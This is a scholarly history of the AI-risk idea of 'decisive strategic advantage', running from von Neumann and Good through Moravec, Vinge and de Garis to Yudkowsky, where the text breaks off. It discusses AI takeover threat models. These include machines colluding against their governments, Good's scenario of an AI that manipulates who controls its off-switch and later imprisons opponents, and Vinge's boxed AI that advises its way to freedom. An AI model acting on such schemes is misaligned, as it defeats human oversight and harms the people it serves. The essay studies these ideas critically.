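# Decisive strategic advantage: the history of an idea in AI risk thought

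## The claim and its four steps

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could take control of the entire world. The phrase is used mostly in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence. Its standard definition comes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2014) book about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead that its technological and other advantages would be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

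Much of the worry about catastrophe from AI has rested on the claim that the first very capable AI, or whoever controls it, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right, the goals of one system or one government could determine everyone's future, with no second try. The claim also appears in policy arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list it among the assumptions of people who want their own country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best humans in every kind of mental work. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, worry that a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack before that happens.

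### What counts as decisive

A lead over the next competitor is not enough for a decisive advantage, which has to suffice against everyone who might resist, even if they act together. In a guest passage for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a ten-thousandfold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team would only need to overcome the main armies, not outproduce the whole economy. Christiano answered that a thousandfold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. These figures are rough, and a sufficiently clever weapon might make scale matter less than he assumed.

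Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the world its holder faces. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. So no fixed level of machine ability is decisive in itself. A system that could overwhelm present defences might not give a decisive advantage in a world where every large state already runs something nearly as good.

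The power to destroy is also different from the power to rule. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, noted that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. That person does not rule the world. Two hostile states that can each wreck the other after absorbing a first strike may together have enough force to end civilisation, but neither can dictate terms to the other because the other could retaliate. Patell and Guest argue that a state can gain a decisive advantage only if it reduces the harm it expects from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which requires a demanding set of technical conditions.

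Ruling also continues after the fighting stops. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He said such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A bomb gives its owner neither power. A machine that killed most of humanity and perished in the same attack would have had the power to destroy but not to rule. Gaining control without killing anyone is also possible, at least in theory. Bostrom imagined a nation with such a large technological lead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Sotala thought the capacity for destruction was worrying enough by itself and called it "major strategic advantage".

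The 2014 definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom treated what the holder would do as a separate question. His historical example is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 until 1949. He thought it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to get one, but it did not try to conquer the world.

Two later definitions also require permanence. Patell and Guest define the term as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines the holder as a leading superpower that can neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then maintain an unassailable world order. An actor that could conquer the world but would lose it within a decade arguably meets Bostrom's 2014 definition but not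 the newer ones. It is cleaner to follow Bostrom and treat the decision to take over the world and the ability to keep it as further steps in the argument.

### Growth, gap, power and use

The argument that runs from the first very capable AI to a single ruler has four steps:

- Growth: AI speeds up its own further improvement.
- Gap: one actor pulls far ahead of all the others.
- Power: the lead in AI becomes the ability to overpower rivals.
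- Use: the leader uses the advantage, and keeps it.

The growth step is usually an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the present-day version, in which AI systems help with the engineering and research behind the next generation, and that generation then helps more. Writers on the subject call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it the takeoff. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days or weeks and slow if it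 lasts years or decades.

Whether a gap opens depends partly on the speed of the takeoff and partly on diffusion, the spread of a leader's ideas and technology to its followers. Followers can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff or steal its files, and the leader often sells them its technology. Christiano thought new technologies normally spread because they are more useful the more widely people deploy them, so a small group of inventors usually gains by letting others have them. Anyone who expects a lasting gap therefore needs to explain why AI would be different.

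Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the usual reasoning for the power step as a chain. AGI would automate most or all labour, large groups of such systems would enormously speed up economic and technological progress, and massive economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. They doubt that this chain leads to complete domination. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite see a problem early in the chain, since even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

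If the leader acts on its advantage and stays dominant, the result is a singleton. The world is then unipolar, with one dominant actor, rather than multipolar, with several of comparable strength. A singleton could also arise without conquest or AI. Bostrom counted a democratic world republic as one, as well as a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed.

To see what each step contributes, suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are developing AI along the same path, with Birch six months behind. If the amount of AI research each company's systems can do in a month doubles once a year, Alder's systems can do about 40 percent more than Birch's. If it doubles every two weeks, six months contain thirteen doublings, and Alder's systems can do about 8,000 times as much. Without the growth step, then, a six-month lead is an ordinary commercial advantage and gives the later steps very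 little support.

If the doubling time stays at two weeks but Birch steals enough of Alder's work to cut the lag to two weeks, Alder is ahead by only a factor of two, and the gap step fails.

Or leave the lag at six months and suppose that Birch's home country has nuclear missiles on submarines. Alder's systems design a perfect missile defence in an afternoon, and the factories need three years to build it. If progress levels off in the meantime, Birch draws level long before the first interceptor is ready. Alder has been brilliant, and probably rich, and has never been in a position to overpower anyone. (If progress does not level off, Alder stays ahead, and the question becomes whether it can find a quicker route than factories.)

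Finally, even if Alder has the defence and the means to disarm every army on Earth, its directors may refuse to use them, or they may seize power, quarrel, and lose it a year later. In either case the use step fails and no lasting singleton results.

If one step fails, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. A wide gap can open without an intelligence explosion, as it did when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The steps also depend on one another. Growth by a factor of 8,000 makes the power step much easier to believe than growth by a factor of two, so doubt about growth carries over to every later step. Even if each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about one in four.

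Current disagreements fit these steps fairly well. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might be unsure about: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use one against the rival. These are doubts about power, gap and use respectively, and a government that holds any of them strongly has less reason to strike first. Rendall and colleagues report an objection to the power step from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to find a rival's submarines or to block all its missiles, even if the attacker had superintelligence. They also cite others who question the gap step because they think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

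### Who is supposed to win

People have made this argument about different kinds of winner. Good in the 1960s, and the writers around 2000 who expected an AI to rewrite itself, had one machine in mind. In the 1980s and 1990s a common picture was a population of machines that would displace humans through competition, with no single machine in charge. Bostrom in 2014 wrote mostly about projects, but warned that the "more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself", which might assert itself against the project that built it. Since 2022 many writers have imagined thousands or millions of copies of one language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text), all working at once. In national security debate the winner is a state, usually the United States or China. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, it is whichever actor, state or company, controls the AI.

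What each step has to establish depends on who the winner is. One possible winner is a population of machines. Grace pointed out that all the running copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different copies may serve different owners, as copies of most software do. Rendall and colleagues observe that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people, but their numbers matter to the gap step only if the copies act together, which has to be argued separately.

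The use step seems easier to defend when the actor is a single machine. A human organisation that could seize the world might hold back out of caution, or because its members feared being the next to lose power to a smaller clique. Bostrom thought that a system that is one unified agent would not have the second reason to hold back, and might not have the first. The machine's behaviour would depend on its goals, so the restraint of past governments is weak evidence of what it would do.

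Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. If they succeeded, the firm that won the race against other firms might not end up with the advantage. A state already has an army, a tax base and a territory, so it may need less from AI than a start-up would. But the rivals it must overpower are other states, some of them with nuclear weapons, so the power step becomes largely a question about retaliation.

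The argument runs into trouble when the winner changes partway through. In a familiar version, AI systems are taking over the research that improves them, American companies have the best systems, and so the United States could come to dominate China. Here the systems are improving, the companies have the lead, and the state gains the power. Patell and Guest acknowledge this problem, since they write about restraint by the American government while companies have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. They reply that the government could buy what it needs, and cite awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. It could also draw closer to the companies over time. Rivals might also believe in close ties that did not exist, which would be enough to frighten them but would not give anyone a decisive advantage.

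Even when a state and a company act as one, the company might not control its own system. Rendall and colleagues write that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy. If the system escaped human control, it might be at the top of that hierarchy instead of the state.

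## Self-improving machines and the first arguments for one dominant machine, 1949 to 1970

The growth step is the oldest of the four. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on automata, a word he used for both living organisms and computing machines. Living things reproduce, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become more elaborate. One of his puzzles was how this could happen, since a machine that builds another machine needs a complete description of its product plus rules for putting it together. That suggests the builder should be more complicated than anything it makes, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

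Von Neumann resolved the puzzle with a theoretical design, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). One unit builds whatever a coded description specifies, a second copies descriptions, and a third switches the other two on in turn. Given a description of itself, the assembly makes a duplicate and attaches a copy of the description. If the description also includes an extra device, the offspring will have that device even though the parent did not. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical size, which he guessed was in the millions of simple parts. Below that size, machines can make only simpler machines, but above it the process "can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

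In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas on the forum LessWrong, the writer lukeprog judged that this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But the process is different. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical chapter, explains that von Neumann's machines could gain complexity through heritable mutations in their instructions, much as organisms do. None of them understands its own design or tries to improve it. Von Neumann also warned that his claim would stay vague until someone defined "complication" properly. He had shown that machines need not lose complexity from one generation to the next, which is a precondition for growth, but he had no theory of how fast they might improve.

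The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technical progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, not superhuman intellects.

In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This would let them accumulate learning, but as a community with no single machine in charge. In a BBC broadcast the same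 year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

### Good's explosion, premise by premise

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, linked the growth of machine ability to machines designing better machines, first in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that someone would eventually have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and could put it to work designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of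 serving human beings.

Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beats everyone at chess or mathematics but fails at something else does not meet this definition.

The second premise, that designing machines is one of these activities, covers the thinking part of engineering but not the rest, such as making, testing and paying for the parts. Good touched on this when he responded to a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". He did not discuss who would make the equipment or how long that would take.

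Good inferred from the two premises that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. So the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People often drop Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. The quotation in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before it, and Good himself left it out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. The claim is much stronger without the proviso. If the machine is not docile, people still need at least one more invention, a way of controlling it, which they must come up with themselves. A machine that would honestly explain how to control it is already fairly well under control,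 so Good assumed much of what anyone worried about the explosion would want him to show.

He nonetheless wanted it built soon. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", but he gives little support for this. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems that microbes and people had created, along with the social problems that the machines would cause. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much. He admitted that he was uncertain whether this value was positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

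Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In the 1958 lecture he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if anyone managed to build one in the next hundred. His description of the machine has so far proved more accurate than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network, working in parallel, that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement.

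### Does each step get harder?

One difficulty with Good's inference is that it compares the machine with "any man however clever", while a machine costing $100 million would be the work of many people drawing on decades of other people's engineering. A machine that could out-design each of them might still fall short of all of them together, and then it could not yet improve on itself. This may not delay self-improvement for long, because Good expected electronic components to run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, and a fast enough machine might do the work of a whole team. But the argument then depends on speed and the supply of hardware as well as on the definition of ultraintelligence.

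Good came closest to discussing how hard the next step would be in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if someone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. This is a guess about a single step, from human ability to well beyond it. In *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted the MIT professor Marvin Minsky making a similar point, that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". Minsky's point is a good reason to doubt that progress would stop at the human level, but it leaves open how quickly machines would move beyond it.

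Suppose every machine in the series can design a better one, as Good said, but the gain halves each time. The second machine is 50 percent more able than the first, the third 25 percent more able than the second, the fourth 12.5 percent more able than the third, and so on. The improvements never end, but there is no explosion, because no machine in the series ever becomes 2.4 times as able as the first.

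The time each step takes matters as well. Suppose that every new machine does research twice as fast as the one before it, and that the first redesign takes a year. How long the next one takes depends on how much more work it requires:

- If each redesign needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Five redesigns take about three years, and on paper an unlimited number fit into four.
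- If each needs twice as much work, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, and every redesign takes a year.
- If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Five redesigns take about 13 years.

The machine can design a better machine in all three cases, but only the first looks like an explosion. The difference also carries over to the gap step. Imagine a rival following the same path six months behind. In the third case the rival is never more than one redesign behind. In the first case, by the time the leader has run through the whole series, the rival has completed seven redesigns. (Physical limits would interrupt the series long before that, but the lead could already be very large.)

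Good did not estimate how quickly designing better machines would get harder, so his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. Later writers modeled the returns to self-improvement, and Bostrom expressed the problem as an equation. Good did establish a more modest but still important point, that once machines can do the designing, progress no longer has to wait for human designers.

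### A growth step without rivals

Good wrote almost nothing about who would own the machine or what others would do about it. Even when he put a price on it, he estimated its value to the whole world. Someone worried about domination would have asked what it was worth to its owner and what everyone else stood to lose.

Good did expect a fast takeoff, at least in 1959. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". There would then be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He was describing a transition for the world as a whole, not one project's lead over another, and he expected it to produce many excellent machines, so his account does not imply a decisive strategic advantage. He worried that people would not have time to adapt, and favoured work on simulating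 intelligence with ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition.

Good's intelligence explosion would not necessarily produce one dominant machine, although his 1965 paper's phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" encourages readers to picture a single winner. The first machine could have many successors, and other people could build their own. An argument for one dominant machine must also show that the first machine, or its owner, could prevent this.

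### Nations and mechanical ministers

Rival powers first appear in lukeprog's timeline in 1966, in an argument by the writer C. Maxwell Cade and a novel by D. F. Jones. Cade argued that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, so a nation would be the one to build it. After spending so much, the nation would want to use the machine to its full capacity, which meant letting it make major decisions of national policy.

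Cade saw a dilemma. If the government restricted the information it gave the machine, the machine's political and economic decisions would be worse. If it set no restrictions, it would in effect surrender control of the nation to the machine. Cade explains better than many later writers how a state that sets out to gain an advantage over other states can end up handing power to a machine. The state does this because it wants good decisions, and the machine does not have to defeat anyone.

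Cade wrote that any major nation under the leadership of a superior, unemotional intelligence "would quickly rise to a position of world domination". He thought this prospect alone guaranteed that somebody would try it, if not in the West then in a country more used to "iron dictatorships". The other major nations would then have to accept mechanical ministers of their own or submit to nations that had them. In the end the whole Earth would come under "a single supreme central authority".

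That final state is close to what Bostrom later called a singleton, but Cade's route to it relied on the quality of the decisions, not on a self-improving machine. Good decisions are probably not enough. They might make a country richer and its diplomacy shrewder, but by 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and Cade did not explain how a wiser government would overcome them.

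The last two stages of his argument are also in tension. If the threat of domination led every major nation to hand its affairs to a machine, as Cade expected, several nations would have superhuman leadership, which looks more like a new balance of power than a single authority. For one nation to prevail, it would have to dominate the others before they could copy it, or have a much better machine. Cade's word "quickly" covers the first possibility, but he gave no reason to think that domination would be faster than imitation. Perhaps the best defence of his view is that followers would need time to catch up if a machine took a major national effort to build, though the leader's success would show them that the effort was worth making.

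lukeprog summarises Jones's novel *Colossus* as an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union to develop superintelligent computers, one of which improves itself enough to take control of the planet. The plot is less of a race than this suggests. The Americans put their computer in charge of their nuclear missiles from the start, so it doesn't need to use its intelligence to gain military power. The Soviets have a similar machine, and the two computers join forces against the governments that built them. Neither country gets ahead of the other, and both lose to the machines. A story isn't evidence about what would happen, but this one shows how a takeover could happen without either rival having a lead, if their machines cooperate and already control the weapons.

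Four years later, Good (1970) described a quieter route to power in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend who should operate the switch, recommend paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later the machine could replace the operators with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines as carefully as they watch that of politicians.

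The machine in Good's story needs no force at first. It gives advice its owners have asked for, and each piece looks reasonable when they accept it. By the time it can imprison people, it controls the institutions that might have switched it off. The story is weak in assuming that the owners keep taking the machine's advice about its own supervision, and that nobody else, such as a rival adviser or a second machine, is in a position to object.

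The story explains how a machine might take over the country that runs it, but not how that country or the machine would then overpower other countries. Where Good touched on relations between states in the paper, he had cooperation in mind. He mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help countries work together. He also called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

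## Machines replacing humans through competition, 1980s and 1990s

Cade, and Good in his later work, wrote about a machine with a government or an owner behind it. An older line of thought, which has no such central figure, began with *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. Butler, a sheep farmer who later wrote *Erewhon*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever to the engines of a great steamship. He argued that machines were selected by their usefulness to people, as animals are by natural selection, and that people were steadily giving them more power to regulate themselves.

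Butler expected machines to gain supremacy as humans came to depend on them. More people each day spent their lives tending machines, and he thought the outcome was "simply a question of time". Machines would then feed humans and on the whole treat them kindly, as humans treat horses and dogs. The only war in the letter is one Butler urged his readers to start, by destroying every machine at once. If they replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that showed their servitude had already begun.

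The letter is half a joke, and Butler gave no date more precise than "in the course of ages." He also saw the weakness in his argument. Machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, so people and machines depended on each other. His only answer was that machines had begun to help make other machines.

### Moravec's robot economy

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would sooner or later maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and human DNA would "find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover.

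In Moravec's scenario, machines take over through ordinary buying and selling, without anyone voting to hand over the world. In a talk at the symposium *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". A company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of a company that doesn't. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile based on an interview, Charles Platt reported that Moravec imagined households choosing to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious, and then one with added intelligence that explains why they shouldn't do what they want to do.

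Moravec (1993) argued in *The Age of Robots* that replacing workers with robots would reduce people's incomes. In a service economy, farm and factory workers spend their wages on services, and the service providers use that money to buy food and goods. Robots that run the farms and factories don't buy services, so money accumulates in those industries. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that no one can afford.

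*Joy to the World*, a review of Bill Joy's work, summarises Moravec's analogy with the placental mammals that wiped out competing marsupials in the Americas. The mammals did not need a plan or a leader to do this. Robots could likewise outbid people for food, water, land and energy until people could not afford enough to survive.

Moravec was cheerful about the prospect of machines replacing humans. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he wrote that the machines could displace humans from existence "rather quickly", but he regarded them as humanity's children and thought people should bow out when they could no longer contribute. In a passage of *Mind Children* that lukeprog quotes, he had also argued for hurrying, because a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later threaten any culture, and a bigger and more competent one would have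 a better chance of surviving.

### Owners, voters and the law

Moravec himself raised the objection that people, unlike marsupials, would own their competitors, at least to begin with. Courts and police would protect their ownership of the robot factories, so robots that did all the work might make people rich. He noted that an employer can replace a worker with something more efficient, but a stockholder keeps collecting dividends until he sells. Total automation would leave a small class of owners and a majority who lived by serving them. He thought the majority would vote to tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth.

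Robots would have no vote in this scheme. Their makers would build corporate law, including human rights and antitrust provisions, into the companies' motives. Further clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to suppress rogue ones, by refusing them services or by force. So Moravec expected competition to leave people on Earth comfortable for a time.

Moravec also explained why the arrangement might not last. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. Companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", though those same people, as voters, were supposed to keep the companies in line. Companies would also move research into space, where energy is cheap and there is no regulation. If the parent company then failed, its research division would carry on with nobody to tax or supervise it.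 Platt told Moravec that police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system looked unstable. Moravec agreed that it was, and said that writing those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

Owning the Earth may not be enough for people to keep it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people keep everything they have on Earth and their economy grows by 3 percent a year, while machines in space start with an economy a hundredth of that size, which grows by 30 percent a year. After fifty years people are more than four times as rich, but the economy in space is over a thousand times as large as theirs. Nobody has taken anything from them, but if the machines now want the planet, people keep it only if the machines go on respecting property rights that they have the means to overturn. Moravec expected the machines in space to want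 it eventually, and told Platt that humanity would not last long after that, though the takeover would be "swift and painless".

The objection is strong against the idea that automation alone must make people destitute. It is weaker over the long run, because it depends on human law still binding the machines once they hold most of the wealth. Moravec offered little evidence either way, only the hope that the machines would keep much of the law built into them.

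### Vinge on why nobody can opt out

Vinge thought competition would eliminate built-in laws much earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous versions. He argued similarly that, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

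Vinge argued that physical confinement would fail because the machine would think much faster than its captors. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that also happened to lead to freedom. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors. The example is weaker than it seems, because the captors would still act on the advice at their own pace and could ignore it. But they would have to ignore it every time, and they presumably built the machine because they wanted its advice.

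Vinge's claim about growth is as strong as Good's. He expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and imagined the human era ending within a month or two of the first superhuman system, or even a day or two. He did not say who would own that system. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a single computer, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from people merging closely with their machines, or from biological improvements to the human brain. The closest he came to describing a winner was reporting a reviewer's worry that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Elsewhere in the essay he remarked that losers in the modern world adopt the winners' tricks, which describes diffusion fairly well.

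### A contest that needs no leader

In Moravec's and Vinge's accounts, the winner is a population of machines or a successor species, and neither account includes a step where one project pulls ahead of its rivals. In the example of the imaginary companies Alder and Birch, if Birch copies everything Alder does on the same day, neither can gain a decisive strategic advantage over the other. But Moravec's argument gets stronger, because neither company can afford to keep a person in a job that a robot does better when its rival has the same robot.

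Displacement through competition requires machines that outperform people, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and slower growth only delays it. Machines gain power by earning and owning more, so nobody has to decide to use an advantage to take over. The United States could hold back while it was the only country with the bomb, but a company that holds back in a crowded market loses customers to its competitors.

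Moravec wanted antitrust clauses that would force overgrown robot companies to split up. This would make it harder for any one company to rule, but the resulting companies would still compete with one another and with people. Protection against rule by a single company may therefore do nothing to stop machines from displacing humans. The idea that machines could displace humans without a single winner returned to writing on AI risk after 2019.

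### Merging, or going to war

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge gradually with their machines, by enhancing their brains or moving their minds into computers, until by 2099 there was no clear distinction between humans and machines. If everyone merged, machines would have no separate humans to displace. But merged people would still have to compete with machines that had never been human, and anyone who declined to merge would be in the position Moravec described. Moravec also allowed for people to convert, but they would have to give up their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth, and a convert who fell behind in space was "likely to be eaten".

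Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was more pessimistic in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, so machines that surpass them will dominate in their place, and he set a scenario of machine rule in 2050. He inferred control directly from intelligence, without Moravec's detail about wages or ownership.

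The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected humans to fight a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that researchers would learn to use computers with as many artificial neurons as the brain within two human generations, and that twenty-first-century politics would then center on which species should be dominant. In *The Artilect War*, he later predicted that humanity would split into three camps: "Cosmists", who want to build artilects; "Terrans", who oppose building them; and "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. He expected the war to be between the Cosmists and the Terrans. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), the programmer Hal Finney found the picture similar to Moravec's, with the Cosmists escaping from an Earth that the Terrans control.

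In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* de Garis wrote that the killing would start when the Terrans tried to exterminate the Cosmists to save the human species. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. Patell and Guest worry about a similar motive for preventive attack between states, but the Terrans fear a machine that nobody controls. De Garis rejected the idea of humans fighting machines, and said in Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis* that people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart.

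His estimate of billions of deaths is much weaker. He took the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century and extrapolated to late twenty-first-century weapons. Weapons have become far deadlier since 1945, but no war since then has killed as many people as the Second World War, so death tolls do not simply rise with the power of weapons. His forecast also depends on people at some point seeing the choice clearly enough to fight over it, which Moravec's robot buyers never do.

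### How the dates held up

In the 1970s Moravec thought cheap microcomputers might match the human brain by the mid-1980s, and around 1978 he added 20 years to that estimate. By 1993 he had compared the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching a whole brain would take about ten trillion operations per second. On that basis he expected robots with reptile-level brains between 2000 and 2010, and human-level robots between 2030 and 2040.

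Moravec forecast in 1988 that $1,000 would buy about ten trillion operations per second by the 2030s. Few people believed this at the time, but Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, called it remarkably accurate. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's *Robot* for a mathematicians' newsletter, Case (2000) found little in the history of AI to support the book's thesis.

Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He expected the first generation to climb stairs, handle everyday objects and work in offices and warehouses by 2010. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* (2026) puts the cheapest humanoid robots at about $16,000, so a mass market is only now coming within reach, and a low price doesn't ensure that a robot is competent. Meanwhile, as Gwern points out, language models write, code and reason well without a body. Moravec was right that reasoning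 is easier to mechanise than perception and movement, but wrong to expect robotics to be the fastest route to general intelligence.

His forecast about jobs was wrong. He told Platt in 1995 that European unemployment was around 15 percent and would essentially never come down. By the mid-2020s the rate in the European Union was about 6 percent.

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not passed. He also said it might never arrive if hardware improvements began to level off in the early 2000s, but they did not. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, 2029, has not passed either. Merging humans with machines is further behind, since brain implants still mostly restore abilities that patients have lost.

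### Joy's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, answered the futurists in *Wired* in April 2000 with the article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He took up two of the existing accounts of how machines might replace humans. People might become so dependent on excellent robots that they had nothing left to do, or the robots might outcompete them for the resources they needed to survive. The first is Butler's idea, though *Joy to the World* traces Joy's version to the manifesto of the Unabomber, the terrorist Ted Kaczynski. Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to him, grouped him with Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had also warned about a technology they understood.

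Moravec answered at the symposium that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". He argued from Joy's own premise that they need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale, and added that competition rewards every small improvement. He expected society to develop something like an immune system against misuse, so that if a laboratory created a disease, a thousand times as many people would mobilise against it.

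The premise of small-scale development no longer fits AI well. The most capable models need enormous amounts of computing to train, and Gwern describes a boom in specialised chips worth many billions of dollars. A government that wanted to stop or slow such projects could try to control the hardware. Few organisations can pay for these projects, so one pulling ahead is also easier to imagine than it was in Moravec's crowded market.

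## The first self-improving AI as sole winner: the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2008

Vinge did not say who would own the first superhuman machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, came to think that ownership hardly mattered, because the machine itself would be the winner. In a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, he imagined AIs taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into four years. Like Good's explosion, this speedup depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

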